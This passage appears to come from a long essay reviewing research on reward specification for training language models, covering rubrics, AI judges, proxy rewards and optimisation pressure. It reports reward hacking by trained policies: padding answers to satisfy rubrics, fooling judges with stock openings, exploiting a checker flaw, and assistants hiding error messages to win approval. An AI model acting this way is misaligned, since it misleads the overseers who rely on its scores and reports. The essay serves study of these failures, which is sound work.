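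A checklist also gives partial credit. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements earns two-thirds of the reward. This helps a policy that would otherwise earn nothing, but it also rewards incomplete answers. Dash and colleagues prove that a checklist gives a better training signal than a single overall verdict under certain conditions, including that the judge errs independently on each item and does not approve too many bad answers. When they let the policy act as its own judge without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1.

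Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, replaced the judge with a program. It checks how many keywords from a reference answer appear in the policy's answer, and in what order, and runs small tests of length and formatting. Averaged over five tests of open-ended writing, a small model trained this way scored 31.1, against 28.3 for one trained with a rubric and a judge. The improvement is real and the reward is exact. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers and picked the keywords, so the program measures similarity to GPT-4o-mini's answers. A summary could lose credit for using "reorganisation" where the reference uses "restructuring".

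By contrast, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared a rule-based program with a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, at deciding whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. In 168 cases where they disagreed, o3 was right 94 per cent of the time. Equivalence is an exact standard, so the fault lay in the program's rules for recognising it. Aggarwal and colleagues then trained a model to reason about several answers and compare them, without a written rubric. Rewards from this model worked better than those from ordinary reward models or rule-based checkers on mathematics, physics and open-ended instructions. However, developers can no longer see which criteria the reward depends on.

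### How systems exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a rubric reward can rise without the answers improving. The judge can credit an answer for criteria it does not meet, or it can grade every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important.

To study the judge's mistakes, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that, according to the judge, a policy had newly learned to satisfy. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three rejected 39 per cent of these newly credited criteria on medical questions early in training and 65 per cent later. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Because only unanimous rejections counted, few are likely to be borderline cases. Often the judge had accepted half of a two-part criterion, or had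 credited an answer with a claim that it only hinted at.

The omissions are harder to fix. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, even with the stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while models that graded without it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, which met more of these criteria but were less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The graders without a rubric were also AI models, so their preference is not conclusive, but a rubric that mostly lists things to include does little to reward brevity.

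Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. When the biases are not planted, researchers need a better judgment of quality to compare with the rubric score. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger model for this, but warns that the model's judgment is not ground truth.

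### Where the inexactness comes back

Suppose a developer writes this rubric for a summary of a company's annual report, with the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that profits fell | 1.0 |
| Gives the main cause | 0.7 |
| Is clear | 0.3 |
| Avoids invented figures | 0.9 |

Every summary gets a definite reward, but "clear" is no more exact than "concise", and there may be no single "main cause" if two causes mattered about equally. The judge still has to say yes or no, so when a summary is borderline "clear", about a tenth of the full reward may depend on little more than a coin toss. The developer could replace "clear" with "has no sentence longer than 25 words", but this would raise the same questions about similarity as "under 100 words".

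Weights are a separate problem that would remain even if every criterion were exact. Summary A is clear but omits the cause, and summary B gives the cause but is unclear. B wins by 0.90 to 0.76, but if the developer had given clarity a weight of 0.8, A would win by 0.79 to 0.76. A rubric supplies the fixed rule for combining criteria that "good summary" lacks, but someone has to choose that rule. Gunjal and colleagues assigned their weights by hand, and the idea of a good summary doesn't determine whether "important" should be worth 0.7 or 0.6.

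Developers also write much broader documents about how their systems should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both combine firm prohibitions with guidance the system must interpret. The constitution relies more openly on judgment, with a short list of things Claude must never do and a long discussion of how to weigh everything else. The Model Spec puts more emphasis on ranking instructions by their source, so that a user cannot override OpenAI's most basic rules.

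A ranking of this kind determines exactly which instruction wins, but only once it is clear that two instructions conflict. If a business tells a chatbot to be thorough and a customer asks for a concise summary, a 400-word answer may satisfy both instructions or neither. Firm prohibitions have a similar limit. "Never help anyone to make a biological weapon" allows no exceptions, and some requests clearly fall under it. But general questions about how diseases spread shade into questions that only someone with bad intentions would need to ask, and the word "help" does not specify where the prohibition begins.

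## From reward to behaviour

Even if developers settled all these questions and could give every output exactly the reward it deserved, training would still have to turn those rewards into behaviour, and exact rewards do not always determine that behaviour.

### When several policies earn the same reward

If a user asks for a prime between 400 and 410, a checker gives a reward of 1 for 401 or 409 and 0 for anything else. A policy that always answers 401, one that always answers 409 and one that tosses a coin between them all earn an average reward of 1, so the reward does not favour any of the three in training.

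Developers might still care which one they get. A teacher who asks for practice examples every day would probably like some variety. But no reward for single answers can insist on the coin toss. If a policy answers 401 with probability p and 409 otherwise, its average reward is

p × r(401) + (1 − p) × r(409)

If 401 and 409 have different rewards, the best policy always gives the answer with the higher reward. If the rewards are equal, every mix of the two answers is equally good, so giving each half the time is never the only best policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general result that any policy mixing the actions of optimal policies is also optimal. For example, no reward of the usual kind can make playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only best strategy.

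When developers train a chatbot on ratings, they usually penalise it for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty there is a single best policy, which keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions to each other. If the starting model gave 401 three times as often as 409, and both answers earn the same reward, the best policy also gives 401 three times as often. The behaviour is then definite, but it depends partly on the text the model learned from before anyone rewarded it.

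### Tasks that no reward expresses

Ties are a mild problem, because every tied policy is acceptable by the reward's measure. Sometimes, though, no reward separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning and depend only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. In one of the paper's three definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if the acceptable policies all earn the maximum and every other policy earns less.

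Their smallest interesting example has two situations and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each situation. No Markov reward expresses this task. The reason is easier to see in a similar case. Suppose a system writes a report in two parts and should use either British or American spelling throughout, with no preference between them. If the reward scores each part separately, the four possible totals are:

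| Part 1 | Part 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| British | British | r₁(B) + r₂(B) |
| American | American | r₁(A) + r₂(A) |
| British | American | r₁(B) + r₂(A) |
| American | British | r₁(A) + r₂(B) |

The top two rows contain the same four numbers as the bottom two. If both consistent reports earn 10, the rewards for the two inconsistent ones must add up to 20, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No reward of this kind can therefore specify "use one spelling throughout", even though that standard is as exact as "the answer is 408".

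Such tasks are not isolated cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward made of several numbers instead of one can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

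For a single report, a simpler remedy is to score the whole report at once and give a reward of 1 if the spelling is consistent. Chatbot training mostly scores whole outputs already. But the problem returns across conversations, because the reward for an answer to one user doesn't depend on what the policy told another. A developer may want a chatbot to give everyone the same answer to a contested question without minding which answer it is. The calculation is the same as for spelling, so the developer has to pick one answer and reward it.

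### When improving a stand-in can do harm

Developers usually don't have the reward they want, so they train on a substitute, or proxy, that they hope is close enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is entirely safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Using the proxy is safe in this sense if no such switch exists.

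Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

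Even the safe proxies fail once policies can be random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else earns 0.5, which is also its true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 by the proxy and 1 in truth, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The result still holds if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, safe proxies that differ from the true reward always exist.

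The theorem assumes that there is a true reward, but an inexact standard gives us many candidates for it. One reading of "concise" might set the limit at 300 words and another at 400, with each giving 1 to a summary within its limit and 0 to a longer one. A policy that writes 300 words half the time and 500 words the other half earns 0.5 on both. A policy that always writes 350 words earns 0 on the strict reading and 1 on the lenient one. Training on either reading could therefore make a policy worse by the other, although both are reasonable.

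It is less clear how worrying this is. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. A policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward does no harm, because training is unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a requirement only an equivalent reward can meet is too restrictive, and proposes a definition with a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, under this definition, a reasonable proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than some reference policy. An inexact proxy can therefore be safe, and the 2025 paper proves that its own method of repairing a proxy produces a safe one. This looser test seems more useful, because a developer who trains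 a chatbot wants it to improve on the version they already have, but the test still needs a true reward to measure that improvement.

### Whether a system pursues its reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks it is wrong to treat the reward as a description of the goal, as these results do. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues from how training works. In the common "policy gradient" methods, the reward controls how strongly an update makes the preceding behaviour more or less likely. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and nothing in that process requires the agent to want reward.

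Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting training updates strengthen habits such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it won't necessarily try to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thought of doing so. Selection for reward also doesn't fully determine the robot's aim. If the robot earns reward for reaching a particular object, and that object is the only red one around, the same rewards select equally for reaching red objects.

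Turner's essay is narrower in scope than its title suggests. A note added in 2023 limits it to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the system does not plan with a model of its environment. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, the writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. A developer who generates a thousand summaries and keeps the one with the highest score is also aiming at reward, whatever model wrote them.

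CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises a later essay in which Turner applies this to specification. One common plan is to capture what people want in a training objective "to a very high degree", and then get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner thinks each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If that is right, a reward only needs to strengthen the right habits, not describe good behaviour exactly, just as a parent can raise a considerate child without a complete definition of consideration. But the developer then has to know which habits a given reward will strengthen, which depends on the habits the AI already has.

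### Training on coin tosses

An extreme test of how much the reward itself contributes is to remove the information from it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on maths problems with several different rewards. They then measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

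| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model tended to give | 24.1 |
| The result of a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. It often reasoned by writing Python code, which it could not run. Its answers were right 61 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 per cent to over 90, even when the rewards were spurious.

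The proposed explanation is that the training algorithm favours some habits over others. It limits how far one update can raise the probability of each word, in proportion to the word's current probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 50 per cent can rise to 60 per cent, but a word at 5 per cent can rise only to 6 per cent. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already tends to do, which happened to be good in this model's case. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little or got worse.

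Critics have questioned both the result and the explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 55 per cent of the time and answered 54 per cent of these unfinished problems correctly, compared with 4 and 2 per cent for a Llama model. Its completion rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Much of the original gain may also have come from the model adapting to the format of the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training which claims to improve reasoning should at least beat the same model with a better prompt.

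Memorisation doesn't seem to fully explain the gains from random rewards, though. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba family, and argue that the proportional limit can't supply a learning signal by itself. They suggest that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

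In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo model, taken from slightly different points in its early training, on the same stored answers and the same coin tosses, so the quality of the answers could not explain any difference. On newly generated problems, with answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. When the researchers replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run passed 23 per cent.

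The best runs need careful reading because results varied enormously from one run to the next. The only way to know which of 32 runs to keep is to compare them with an answer key, which brings back the information that the coin tosses left out. Read this way, Mao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues largely agree that random rewards sometimes help but can't be relied on. Shao and colleagues themselves say, in the 2026 revision of their abstract, that the gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The experiments support Turner on one point, that a reward specifies behaviour only together with a starting point, because the same rewards produced different behaviour in different models. They don't support the idea that rewards needn't be accurate, since correct rewards did better in every undisputed comparison.

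### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

If training can work despite random verdicts, it can presumably work despite some careless or undecided raters. The optimistic case is that random errors average out over many verdicts and most outputs are clear cases, so a standard that is inexact in borderline cases will still push a policy in the right direction.

There is good evidence that random errors in rewards mostly slow learning, at least when the rewards come from automatic checkers. With limited training time, they can also lower the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers and AI judges. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the training questions, and the model's accuracy still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent with accurate rewards. With 50 per cent reversed, the rewards carried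 no information and the model learned nothing. A Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent.

In a borderline case, where raters choose at random between a 400-word summary and a 410-word one, neither length gains a lasting advantage. The policy may write either, which is fine because both are acceptable.

Small biases cause trouble when raters share them. Suppose raters choose the longer of two summaries 51 per cent of the time when the lengths differ by ten words. No single verdict looks unreasonable. But if most comparisons are between summaries of similar length, the comparison formula gives each extra ten words about 0.04 points. Thirty such steps, from 300 words to 600, add 1.2 points, and the fitted reward predicts that 77 per cent of raters would prefer the 600-word summary. This resembles the sorites paradox, except that each step contains a small bias instead of a false premise. Collecting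 more verdicts of the same kind would only measure the bias more precisely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, makes systematic error the centre of his case against human ratings. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on LessWrong, quotes the argument from Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities". It runs roughly as follows:

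1. Raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The model that best predicts their ratings must therefore predict the errors as well.
3. A system that maximises predicted ratings will favour outputs that cause raters to err.
4. If the system is powerful enough and maximises perfectly, the result is fatal.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. For example, some reward models preferred a fabricated web search to an honest admission of ignorance, and some assistants could gain approval by hiding error messages. The final step assumes much more, including that the system can reshape the world and that training makes it pursue ratings without limit. Turner argues against that last assumption.

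One participant in the dialogue asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model should be catastrophic, when it would seem to lose only a little value where it is wrong. The other replies that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that ratings are "spectacularly far off" in many situations. For example, people remember a day at a theme park mainly for its rides, although they spent most of it in queues, and they misjudge how much a long commute will affect them.

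The questioner then makes what I take to be the most interesting reply for an inexact standard.

A person's idea of happiness is vague, so the AI has no exact target. With enough examples, training might still narrow the possibilities until only differences that nobody minds remain. The respondent compares this to a customer who asks for a "flurgle" without knowing whether the word means a chair or a petunia. Handing over a petunia does not in itself give the customer what they want.

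The comparison works for a word whose possible meanings have nothing in common, but it works badly for "concise". All the ways of making "concise" precise agree about the clear cases, so a policy that respects those cases satisfies every reading. The questioner's reply therefore seems right for familiar summaries, but it is weaker for new kinds of output, where raters have not yet had any clear cases to mark.

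### Why harder optimisation needs a better reward

How much error a reward can contain also depends on how hard training pushes on it. Suppose a reward model scores several equally good summaries, and each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A developer keeps the summary with the highest score. Since the summaries are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the luckiest error:

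| Number of candidates | Expected error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The errors average zero over all the candidates, but not over the winners. Having four independent raters judge each summary would halve the random error and every figure in the table, but would not reduce any error that all four raters share.

Choosing the highest-scoring summary still helps, because real summaries differ in quality. If quality and scoring error each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 summaries is on average 1.77 points better than a typical one, and its score overstates its quality by another 1.77. With 1,000 candidates, both figures rise to 2.29, so the chosen summary is better even though its score is less accurate.

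A rare, large error in a reward model is more dangerous than common, small ones. Suppose one summary in 1,000 is worthless but gets a higher score than any good summary. The chance that the top-scoring summary is worthless is about 1 per cent with 10 candidates, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000, although the reward model is equally accurate in all three cases. A developer who checked the model on a few hundred random summaries would probably miss the error.

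Researchers have known for some time that this happens in training. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its scores, and optimised against the smaller ones. The reward measured by the large model rose at first, then levelled off and fell as optimisation continued. The results followed regular curves, but the "true" reward was itself a model, which always gave a definite score.

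Newer studies suggest that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy trained with it ended at 0.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 per cent with a sound checker. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the policy did not exploit the fault. In another study, stock openings could fool an AI judge, and 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training, because training changes the outputs it has to judge. One checker rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one.

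The review's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the evidence covers programs and AI judges far more than human raters. But human raters are not obviously safer, because a policy can learn to please a tired rater just as it can learn to fool an AI judge.

### How bad the worst case can be

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models optimisation without limit. In the model, people assign a value to every possible state of the world, and an AI agent has its own values. Developers run a test that guarantees the two sets of values are similar, then let the agent optimise with ever greater power. The agent's values count as catastrophic if this always drives the world towards the state that people value least.

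Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches:

| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An agent can agree with people about three states out of four and still cause a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to allow this, however many states there are. In a version with continuous states, a catastrophic agent can pass any test that tolerates some disagreement, because its values can match people's almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst state.

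Knowing everything people care about would not be enough either, because an agent could still weigh those things differently. A restaurant agent might value both meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but give so much weight to meals that it serves as many as possible and abandons satisfaction altogether.

Another of their theorems is more encouraging for inexact standards. If people regard many states as perfect, a catastrophic agent must be wrong about all of them and at least one more. Suppose a report has 100 possible summaries, 30 of them perfect. An agent's values must then be wrong about at least 31 summaries to be catastrophic. A standard that many outputs fully satisfy can therefore tolerate more error than one that always ranks a slightly better output higher. This protection is partial, because an agent that wrongly rates one terrible summary as perfect could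 still choose it from among the 31 it rates equally.

These proofs make the strong assumptions that people have an exact value for every state, that the agent pursues only its own values, and that its power grows without limit. The theorems also show only that catastrophic values can pass the test. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked values in their proof are not natural, and that a strong test would usually let through well-aligned ones. They have no estimate of how likely training is to produce catastrophic values. Anyone who accepts Turner's account of reward would also question whether a trained system has a single set of values that it maximises.

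The results support limiting optimisation more than perfecting the reward. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the top one. If one summary in 1,000 were worthless, as in the earlier example, picking at random from the top tenth would select it 1 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for taking the best of 1,000. However, in the model without worthless summaries, the quantilizer's choice would be 1.24 points better than a typical summary on average, instead of 2.29. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar purpose. Skalse and colleagues also advise developers to validate a policy before releasing it, however good its reward.

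This caution is unnecessary for a problem like 17 × 24, where answers can be checked exactly. A developer can sample a thousand answers and keep any that equals 408, because the number of attempts doesn't affect whether it is correct.
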